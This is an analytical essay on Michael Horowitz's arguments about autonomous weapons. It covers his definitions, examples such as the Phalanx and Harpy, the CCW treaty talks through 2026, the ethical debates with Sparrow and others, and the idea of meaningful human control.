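# Michael Horowitz on autonomous weapons and the killer robots debate

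## What an autonomous weapon is, and the campaign to ban them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots, and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants those governments to write a new treaty. The dispute is about law and ethics, but a good part of it has always been about which weapons count as autonomous.

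Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has taken part in this dispute as a scholar and an official. He directs Perry World House, the university's institute for global affairs. He was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he worked with Paul Scharre. *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?* (Horowitz and Scharre 2014) announced a CNAS project on "Ethical Autonomy", which produced much of his early writing on the subject. He had worked for the US Defense Department before 2016 and returned to it under President Biden. According to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview, Horowitz then oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

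### Who selects the target

Most later definitions resemble those the Pentagon issued in 2012 with the first version of that directive. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after its activation. A human-supervised autonomous weapon is a sub-type designed to let an operator end an attack, for instance after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, similarly distinguished that year between weapons with a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

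Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on how intelligent it is. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out that people use "autonomy" to refer to the degree of human supervision, the complexity of the machine and the kind of task it performs, and that these vary independently. A mine and a toaster, for example, are both simple mechanical devices that work with no human in the loop, but they perform different kinds of task. Engineers could make a missile much better at recognising tanks without making it an autonomous weapon, as long as a person still chooses which tank it will hit.

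In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) slightly changes the Pentagon's definition. He defines autonomous weapons as those designed to select and engage targets "not previously designated by a human". In a note, he explains the phrase by pointing out that soldiers sometimes fire several munitions at several targets at once. A pilot who meets a formation of enemy aircraft, for example, may launch a salvo at the whole group. The American sensor fuzed weapon releases smaller munitions that each home in on a vehicle in a cluster of tanks. No human assigns each munition a particular tank, so on a strict reading the munitions do some of the selecting. But a human has designated the group, and Horowitz considers that enough to keep the weapon out of the autonomous class.

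The phrase builds on the 2015 paper, in which Scharre and Horowitz wrote of targets that no human "has decided" to attack. They chose that wording partly to reserve the word "decision" for people. Anyone who writes that a weapon decides has to explain what deciding means for a machine, and Scharre and Horowitz preferred to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will.

### The definition applied to five weapons

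An unguided bomb dropped by a B-29 in the Second World War is clearly not an autonomous weapon, because it does not select its target. It has no seeker and cannot correct its course, so where it lands depends on the crew's aim and the wind.

The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, is harder to classify because nobody needs to guide it after launch. The pilot usually relies on radar data to fire at an aircraft too distant to see. The missile flies out on internal navigation, then finds its target with its own radar. Some missiles of this type carry no data on the particular aircraft. They fly to a point in the sky, switch on a seeker and attack whatever matches their parameters, so the pilot has to plan the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the seeker turns on. The Pentagon counts these "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous on the condition that crews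 use them this way. Horowitz agrees that the AMRAAM is not an autonomous weapon.

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. Normally an operator identifies a threat and fires. If more missiles arrive than a person can handle, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer picks targets and fires according to preset rules, and can stop it with a second switch. In this mode the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon because no human selects the individual targets, and it is human-supervised because an operator can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the operator may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot and may only be able to prevent later ones. They counted at least 30 countries that had defences of this sort or were developing them, and nearly all of these systems targeted objects rather than people.

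The Israeli Harpy has no human supervisor. It is a loitering munition, in effect a slow cruise missile, that searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into any that meets its criteria. The person who launches it knows the kind of target but not which radar it will destroy. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars. The Harpy can fly about 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM flies 90 kilometres at over 1,200 kilometres an hour and is in the air for only about four and a half minutes. A crew that fired a HARM without a particular radar in mind would almost certainly waste it. The HARM is therefore semi-autonomous and the Harpy autonomous, even though the Harpy's sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's.

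The newest case comes from Ukraine, where pilots steer one-way attack drones over a data link that Russian jamming keeps cutting. Horowitz described to Schneider a fix he calls "last-mile autonomy", in which software on the drone, possibly with a library of permitted targets, completes the attack if the link fails in the last kilometre. He did not say how he would classify such a drone, but under his definition it depends on whether a human designated the target. If the pilot had already picked out a vehicle and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the link drops before the pilot has picked a target and the software searches for something that matches its library, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

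### Why the wording matters

If "select" instead covered any weapon that senses a target and steers towards it, the first autonomous weapon would be a German torpedo of the Second World War, the *Zaunkönig* (Wren). It ran straight for 400 meters and then switched on two underwater microphones, which picked up the noise of a ship's propeller and steered the torpedo to it. Scharre and Horowitz write that, on this definition, autonomous weapons would be about seventy years old and the whole discussion "a lot of fuss for nothing". But they note that a submarine crew found a ship first and fired at that ship, and the microphones only corrected the aim.

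This seems right about the torpedo, but it means that whether a homing weapon is autonomous depends partly on the tactics of the people firing it, which nobody can establish by taking the weapon apart. Flight time is still enough to classify the HARM and the Harpy, but not a Ukrainian drone, whose hardware is the same whichever way the crew uses it.

Scharre and Horowitz also based their definition on the premise that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today", so they wrote that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. This protects precision-guided missiles, which they credit with reducing civilian deaths, from a carelessly drafted ban. It also means that a weapon's long use counts in its favour before anyone has examined it. The premise has become harder to defend. In 2026 Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous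 weapon systems since the early 1980s, referring to guns like the Phalanx, which the 2015 paper had treated as a notable exception.

### What the campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force", and its petition asks for a treaty that bans killer robots. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) urged the CCW states to adopt a mandate in November 2026 to negotiate a legally binding instrument on the use of these weapons.

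Horowitz's 2016 essay cites Human Rights Watch for two of the main reasons for a ban. The first is that autonomous weapons would be prone to error and hard to predict, so it is doubtful that they could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The second is the accountability gap. If such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be no human who can fairly be held responsible. The coalition also objects on moral grounds to machines that reduce people to data, and it worries about racial bias. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged states to agree on a treaty quickly because autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible.

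In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz complained that the activists had not said clearly what they wanted to ban, and that calling for a ban before understanding the weapons was "putting the cart before the horse". The first complaint is much weaker now. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also wants a treaty, asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Ships could keep the Phalanx under that proposal, subject to limits.

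### The talks in Geneva

The CCW is a framework to which states add a protocol for each kind of weapon. Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war. But the CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The member states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its instructions became more concrete very slowly. In December 2021 the member states told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", because they had not agreed whether the instrument would be legally binding. By September 2025 a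 group of 42 countries considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 did.

The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. The fullest account of the text is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts describe LAWS as combinations of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude attacks in which the person planning or carrying out the attack determines both the specific target and the timing. This is close to Horowitz's "not previously designated by a human", but he sets no condition about timing. A pilot firing an AMRAAM determines both the target and the timing. An officer who programs a munition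 to wait for one particular ship has chosen the target but arguably not the timing, so the weapon might count as LAWS under the Geneva text but as semi-autonomous under Horowitz's definition.

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, was to decide what to do with the elements. The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol and have a draft ready in 2027. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and delegates spent the week in informal session.

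Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the talks from the perspective of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The remaining text was a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with the same verb used in 2021. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms that states agreed to two more years of work, to 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

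Most governments had wanted more. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters similarly reported "around 100" in a story that The Express Tribune carried as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) cites a Politico report in which two European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted. In October, 163 states had voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where a majority suffices, to urge CCW members to move on to negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states,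 including China, abstained.

The experts meet again on 1 March 2027. Their 2028 report must recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. This report also requires consensus, so Russia and the United States can each still block it. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a separate process outside the CCW. A treaty made that way would not need their consent, but it would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined.

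## Whether autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves

Some objections to autonomous weapons would no longer apply if the weapons worked well enough, but others would stand even if they never hit the wrong person. Philosophers of war call a weapon *malum in se*, or evil in itself, when using it is wrong whatever the results, and poison gas is a standard example. Horowitz considers both kinds of objection in his 2016 *Dædalus* essay, though he leaves aside whether the weapons offend the public conscience. He concludes that whether the objections hold depends on whether the machine replaces a missile's guidance, a vehicle's crew or a general's staff.

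### Munition, platform and operational system

A munition is a missile or similar device. Horowitz imagines an autonomous one with instructions to attack any amphibious landing craft in a given area, and the Harpy, which hunts radars, is an existing example. A platform, such as a ship or an aircraft, fires munitions. The Phalanx is arguably an autonomous platform, but Horowitz's main example is an imaginary Reaper drone with new software that lets it fly around the world, find a particular person or group and launch missiles at them. In 2016 no military seemed to be planning such a drone. An operational system would stand in for commanders, and Horowitz knew of none, even in research. It would estimate the odds of winning, choose whether to attack, draw up the plan and direct the people or machines that carried it out.

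Horowitz worries more as the machine takes over more of the judgement. Autonomous munitions concern him least, because the person who fires one has already decided that force is necessary in that place and against that kind of target. An autonomous platform itself determines whether to use force. With an autonomous operational system, a person might only switch it on. Horowitz adds in a note that autonomous munitions may not be autonomous weapons at all, depending on the definition.

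### Telling soldiers from civilians

Just war theory and the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. Critics doubt that a machine can follow these rules. A human soldier may hold fire when an enemy starts to put down his rifle, but a robot ordered to kill him would shoot. Machines follow their programming more reliably than people follow orders, but this also makes them prone to fail in conditions the programmers did not foresee. Weapons from different countries might also react to one another in ways nobody intended. Horowitz compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-speed trading algorithms made the stock market plunge.

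He replies that these arguments can also favor autonomous weapons. Human soldiers commit war crimes out of rage and revenge, and make mistakes when they are tired. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argues that machines could therefore kill fewer civilians. A robot could also be put in more danger than a soldier would accept to confirm its target. Horowitz doubts that armies would deploy unpredictable weapons, because such weapons would be worse at accomplishing their missions.

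The philosopher Robert Sparrow wants a ban but accepts part of Arkin's case. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) points out that anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians, and that a tank looks unlike a car on radar or in infrared. Machines might do better than people in such settings, but he thinks they will fail for the foreseeable future against insurgents or infantry in cities. In some countries men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A sensor may not be able to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush.

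Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard, which is how soldiers actually behave. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, a soldier who negligently kills two cannot defend himself by citing the average. His argument seems right about blame but less convincing about the choice of weapons. A government with only imperfect weapons available has good reason to prefer the one that kills fewer civilians, and Horowitz insists on comparing autonomous weapons with existing ones in realistic situations.

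Horowitz finds little new at the level of munitions. The Harpy will destroy a radar whether it is on a school or a military base, but the weapon is simple enough that its user can foresee this. He makes an exception for future missiles that might loiter for days and cross the world in search of a particular ship or person. An autonomous platform might be acceptable in a small area that is clearly a war zone, but drones patrolling for insurgents would be much riskier. An operational system could produce plans that followed logically from its programming but that the people carrying them out could not predict. The exception for long-range missiles suggests that the three levels are only a rough guide, since a munition that can search for long enough over a large enough area raises the same problems as a platform.

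Horowitz's point about military incentives is also limited. Armies have strong reasons to avoid weapons that miss, but weaker reasons to avoid a weapon that reliably hits its target and also kills people nearby.

Horowitz returned to the dangers of interaction between rival forces in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which summarises a talk of the same name, he focused on how the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control might affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his view that a country fighting at machine speed may win sooner but may also lose sooner. A government that expects to lose within hours has a reason to strike first. This danger arises from how rival forces behave together and could exist even if every weapon obeyed the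 laws of war, so it is not a reason to call any one weapon evil in itself.

### Who answers for the killing

Horowitz explains the accountability gap with the example of a commander who sends a robot soldier to clear a building where he suspects insurgents are hiding. The robot kills everyone inside, including people who were not fighting. A court could try a human soldier for this, but it cannot punish a robot. The programmer may never have imagined the situation, and the commander may have had no reasonable way to predict what the robot would do. Horowitz pairs the accountability gap with moral offloading, the fear that soldiers and leaders will stop feeling responsible for killing because they neither understand the machine's choices nor answer for them.

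Horowitz's main reply is that critics imagine the weapon as an agent when it is a tool. Whoever activates it has a duty to ensure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave properly, and armies can train operators to understand the machine and to feel accountable for it. Armies could also hold commanders responsible for a robot's crimes, as they generally do for those of a commander's unit. Horowitz concedes that this would arguably be unfair to a commander whose robot malfunctioned through no fault of his own, but it would give commanders a strong incentive to use robots only where they were very confident in them.

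The incentive is real, but punishing a blameless commander does not close the gap, because the critics wanted someone a court could *fairly* blame. Horowitz also mentions vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs committed by their employees. This works better for compensation, because someone can owe money without being guilty.

Sparrow finds a tension in calling the weapon a tool, because the more its supporters praise its ability to make complex choices without a human, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its user's intention. Horowitz's replies are open to this criticism, since he answers the first objection by describing a machine that discriminates well and the second by describing a mere instrument. But Sparrow does not press the point far. He suspects that the argument about responsibility requires richer autonomy than many planned weapons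 will have.

The accountability gap also exists for other weapons. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft, and nobody was personally accountable for the malfunction. Horowitz asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard than that. The case shows that armies already tolerate an accountability gap, but they may be wrong to, and one could equally take the case as a reason to tighten the rules for Patriots.

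On moral offloading, Horowitz cites research that found similar rates of post-traumatic stress among drone pilots and pilots in cockpits. This is decent evidence that distance alone does not numb people, but weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because a drone pilot still chooses the target and fires.

Horowitz thinks responsibility at the munition level would work nearly as it does now, because a person still fires at what they believe is a legitimate target. Training would matter most for platforms, because an operator who does not understand the mission or the machine could create a gap in responsibility, though clear rules might prevent it. He sees "a real and significant risk of moral offloading" only at the operational level, where people might stop feeling responsible for casualties if an algorithm planned the war.

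### Whether it matters that a machine does it

Some critics would object even to a machine that made no mistakes and had a fully accountable owner. They hold that killing a person can be acceptable only if someone has chosen to kill them, and that a machine cannot make that choice because it is not a moral actor. The philosopher Peter Asaro writes that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Christof Heyns, a legal scholar who reported to the United Nations on unlawful executions, argued that decisions about life and death in war may require compassion and intuition.

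Horowitz accepts that the dignity argument has moral force, but asks what difference the manner of death makes to the dead. He does not see why an instant death from a machine's bullet is worse than being burned or bludgeoned by a person. He writes that the argument "may romanticize warfare". Humans have long killed one another impersonally and on an industrial scale, as on the first day of the Somme, when the British suffered nearly 60,000 casualties, and when American bombers burned Tokyo.

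The history does show that human control of a weapon doesn't guarantee respect for the victim. But many people condemn the firebombing of Tokyo, so it is an odd standard for what is permissible. Sparrow answers the question about the dead more directly, pointing out that mutilating a corpse is a war crime even though it causes no suffering. This suggests that how people treat their enemies matters apart from the harm they do.

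Horowitz's most difficult example is an enemy radar on the roof of a hospital. A Harpy cannot recognise the hospital, so the person who launches it has to make sure there is a lawful target in the area. A more advanced platform might identify the hospital and leave the radar alone. The patients would live, which is a large gain by the standard of the first objection, but the weapon's better discrimination would strengthen the other two objections. A machine would be judging which targets are lawful, which the dignity argument forbids, and an officer might check less carefully because he expected the machine to check for him.

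Engineers could avoid part of this by letting the software cancel an attack but never add a target. Such a weapon would hit only targets that a Harpy without the software would also have hit, so it is hard to see how the extra check could wrong anyone. The dilemma remains for a machine that must choose among people, such as a drone hunting insurgents.

On dignity, Horowitz again sees no new problem with munitions. A platform that attacks ships or aircraft on a clear battlefield troubles him less than one that operates in a city. He is fairly relaxed about fixed defences, which he compares with a clearly labelled electric fence, and he mentions the SGR-1, a South Korean gun that faces the demilitarised zone. He thinks operational systems pose the greatest challenge, but he leaves open whether a machine that wrote the battle plan while human soldiers chose every target would be better or worse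 than a drone that hunted insurgents by itself. The critics' own principle seems to favour the machine-written plan, since humans would choose each person killed, even though the machine would have decided whether to fight at all.

Sparrow tries to strengthen the dignity argument. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons, so that an attack is a relationship between the one who kills and the one who dies. That relationship is missing if the robot does the killing, but it may survive if the robot is only an officer's means of killing, as it presumably does when an officer fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow concedes that the second description fits many autonomous weapons better. But he argues that the means can itself be disrespectful, because most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone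 treats him "like vermin". That makes the objection partly a matter of convention, and he admits that it is much weaker than critics might like, though he still thinks it strong enough to justify a treaty.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if it obeys every rule of war. Their argument does not depend on public feeling. In their view, soldiers may kill each other because each side's soldiers give up their right not to be attacked in return for the same concession from the enemy. They can make this concession only to someone who can bear duties and understand the value of a life. A machine cannot understand that value, so it never receives permission to kill. Nor can the officer pass on his own permission, just as an accountant who may read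 a client's papers may not send them to another firm.

Skerker and colleagues anticipate the reply that a machine clever enough to follow the laws of war must be a moral agent. They answer that a machine with no moral understanding could still outperform soldiers by avoiding errors such as mistaking a camera for a gun or reacting too late.

This is the better argument of the two, but it can conflict with soldiers' interest in facing whichever enemy is more likely to recognise their surrender. If that enemy is a machine, Skerker and colleagues must say that soldiers cannot consent to facing it, however much they would like to. They also grant that an unsophisticated weapon is merely the means by which a person kills, so their argument does not challenge Horowitz's verdict on simple munitions. They take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives that a better weapon might save.

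### What Horowitz fears in 2026

Some people still believe that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. Hale (2026) reports in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* that António Guterres called them "morally repugnant" in July. Horowitz has moved in the opposite direction. When Schneider asked him to imagine drones that outperformed an exhausted soldier "on their fifth cigarette", he replied that the ethical arguments against them were "not that persuasive", as long as humans remained responsible and accountable. He thinks people confuse moral objections with reasonable doubts about whether the weapons work.

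Much of his argument depends on the condition that humans remain accountable. In 2016 he treated whether they could as an open question. In 2026 he starts from the fact that American law and treaties already require human responsibility for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous missile. But that requirement does not settle whom a court can fairly blame for the robot in the building. Nor does the condition answer Skerker and colleagues, who think the responsible officer is the one who does wrong.

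Elke Schwarz criticises the whole approach in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs. She would ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future instead of what makes a weapon legally compliant. Horowitz had acknowledged a version of this concern in 2016, when he made an exception in his conclusions for the risk that autonomous weapons might lead political leaders to see no downside to unjust wars. He noted that artillery and manned aircraft had raised similar fears, but did not try to estimate the risk.

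Horowitz now worries most about systems closer to the operational level of autonomy, which he had called far from technically possible. He told Schneider about Maven Smart System, a dashboard for senior American commanders that combines intelligence from many sources and may produce increasingly specific recommendations. Commanders still make the decisions, so Maven is not the autonomous planner described in the 2016 essay. The danger is automation bias, which means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Soldiers in the field have training and procedures to guard against it, but senior leaders may not.

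Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that people are most likely to stop looking for errors early in a technology's life, when they tend to think it works better than it does. Later, the technology may improve faster than its reputation, and people then trust it too little. His example of good judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers indicated an American nuclear attack in 1983. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction. An officer with a more impressive machine might be less inclined to doubt it.

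This weakens the reassurance in the 2016 essay, where Horowitz wrote that humans were unlikely to want to give up so much control over war. Commanders could give up that control without wanting to. Horowitz had distinguished an algorithm that conducts the planning from one that only informs human judgement. If a commander accepts every recommendation, that distinction gradually disappears, even though the commander keeps full formal authority.

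### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A drone attack in Ukraine is a harder test of Horowitz's confidence about munitions. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported in August that one of the drones had been fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drones, about six in all, had cameras but no antennas and emitted no radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Investigators read the unencrypted code and found the kinds of target the software could recognise. They believe that an operator chose the petrol station and that the drone then picked an object there, such as a propane tank.

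The investigators were Ukrainian, and the published photographs show other drones from the attack, but the details are consistent. The drone's final moments are less certain. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it crashed into a wall and its debris killed the three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. In either case, it seems to have missed whatever target it had selected.

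Even Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he notes that humans chose both the petrol station and gas containers as the target, and he compares the drone to the Harpy. The drone may even be semi-autonomous by Horowitz's definition. If a pilot who fires at a cluster of tanks has designated all of them, an operator who picks a petrol station has arguably designated its propane tanks.

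Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees an accountability gap, because the operators chose "a target category, not a victim", and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. That may well make prosecution difficult, but moral responsibility is clearer than in the case of the robot soldier. Someone sent explosives to a city petrol station, where civilians were likely to be, and could foresee the danger without knowing which tank the software would choose. Horowitz's view that responsibility rests with the person who launches a munition holds up fairly well here.

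In 2016 Horowitz thought armies were very unlikely to use autonomous munitions unless these were demonstrably better than semi-autonomous ones, but that prediction has not held up. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing its autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May, and some of them failed to explode. These drones do have one advantage for the attacker, since they have no link to a pilot that can be jammed, but this also means that no pilot can see civilians through the camera and turn away. Horowitz told Schneider that he was not very worried about unreliable swarms in American hands, but allowed that other militaries might be a concern. The parts are not hard to get, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Nvidia does not sell the drone's computer in Russia, but it is available there through resale markets.

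The dignity argument hardly applies to Zaporizhzhia, since the drone was looking for a tank of gas. It applies much better to an earlier attack near Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers there whom AI had identified as targets. The manufacturer said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. These drones were munitions, and Horowitz saw no new problem of dignity at that level. But his examples were weapons that seek radars and landing craft, and he never explained why his conclusion should also hold for munitions that seek people.

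## What counts as meaningful human control

Horowitz defends autonomous weapons on the condition that people remain responsible for what the weapons do, and it is hard to hold people responsible for something they do not control. Many campaigners and governments ask for "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British NGO, introduced the phrase to the debate in a 2013 report on British policy, though an article on robotic warfare had used it about a decade earlier. Meaningful human control was a major theme when CCW states first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014, but nobody had defined it precisely.

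In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre tried to define "meaningful human control". They worried that without a definition the phrase would become "an empty platitude", or lead to bad policy if diplomats wrote it into an agreement.

### Two readings and three problems

On one reading, meaningful human control is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey the existing laws of war, and it adds nothing to those laws. They are the same whether a soldier fires a rifle or launches a weapon that finds its own targets. On the other reading, which Horowitz and Scharre call maximalist, a weapon that satisfied every existing rule would still be illegal if it lacked meaningful human control. Some maximalists argue that the law has always implied this, and that nobody had to write it down because there was no way to use force without direct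 human control.

Horowitz and Scharre identify three problems that advocates say the existing rules leave unsolved: the accountability gap, moral responsibility and controllability. On moral responsibility, some argue that a human should weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, even if a machine could do so lawfully, because the judgement is moral as well as legal. Controllability matters because a weapon that is lawful when it works may be very dangerous when it fails, since a single fault could send it after many wrong targets.

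Horowitz's 2016 essay relied on armies' reluctance to deploy unpredictable weapons, but the primer notes that a government trying to keep pace with its rivals may accept more risk. The primer does not choose between the two readings, but it says any useful definition must address all three problems.

### What Article 36 and ICRAC asked for

Article 36 set three requirements in 2013. The operator and the people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

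The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, asked for more in 2014. It wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and to be able to react to any change since they planned the attack. They would need time to think about the target, whether the attack was necessary and what else it might damage. They would also need a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly, which Article 36 had not asked for.

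Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons let a commander redirect or abort a projectile in flight. ICRAC's criteria would therefore arguably outlaw even the sling, while failing to address what is new about autonomy. They prefer Article 36's word "adequate".

Their objection is strong against a rule for all weapons, but weaker against the same rule applied only to weapons that search for a long time. The ability to abort an attack matters more when there is more time between launch and impact, because more can change. A thrown stone lands within seconds, but a Harpy can search for hours, and an ambulance may park beside the target radar in that time.

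### The button and the light

Horowitz and Scharre borrow an example from Asaro and Article 36 to show what "meaningful" excludes. Whenever a light bulb goes on, a person in a room presses a button that fires a weapon. A human fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets or the consequences, so a wire could do the same job.

A fighter pilot who fires a missile such as the AMRAAM beyond visual range can look similar, since the pilot knows the target only through sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre nonetheless think the pilot has meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the potential targets and the overall situation to judge whether this particular shot is lawful and appropriate.

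They go on to show how much control varies in current warfare. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff and commanders did that. Each person relies on the others and answers for their own part. From these cases Horowitz and Scharre draw three components of meaningful human control:

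- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and armies have trained its operators, so that the operators control its use effectively.

The person with the button fails the first two. A missile that nobody can recall can still pass the third if its crew understands its limits and how it will behave.

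This distinction between the two cases is sensible, but it depends mostly on what the person is thinking. A pilot who fires whenever the display marks an aircraft as hostile is no different from the person with the button, and automation bias makes this behavior more likely. Inspectors can examine test results and training records, but they cannot easily check whether a decision was informed and conscious.

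### Whether current practice can set the standard

Horowitz and Scharre derive their components of meaningful human control from what accepted uses of weapons have in common. They also hold that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armies now use "without controversy". They therefore wrote their test so that all such weapons pass.

Particular uses of a weapon can still fail the test. The primer counts automatic air defences among the weapons under meaningful control, yet its real-world example of an accountability gap is the Patriot case of 2003. Both judgements can be right if the Patriot's crew lacked the training or information that the components require. But the method cannot show that accepting a whole class of weapons was a mistake. A standard derived the same way in 1980 would presumably have had to allow anti-personnel mines, which most states have since banned.

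Accepted practice is also less settled than the primer implies. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) describes the Brimstone, a British missile that could search a "kill box" chosen by its operator and attack what it found there. The original version had only this autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that let a person select the target with a laser.

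Horowitz and Scharre could answer that the Brimstone always drew some controversy, and that a mode unsuitable for Afghanistan might be acceptable against a column of tanks in a desert. Their components do allow for context. But the people who wrote those rules of engagement had to judge how much control was enough, and they could not have judged that just from how the missile was already being used.

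### Control over each attack

The primer leaves open who must exercise control. It could be the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders a particular attack, or even the engineers who design the weapon. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave a definite answer in a briefing paper for CCW delegates.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its user, timely human action and the potential for timely intervention, and accountability. Much of this resembles the primer, and their demand for intervention is milder than ICRAC's because they allow another machine to intervene. The main difference is that they require human legal judgement for every individual attack. They infer this from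 Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which puts the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Under their requirement, a general's approval of a campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order.

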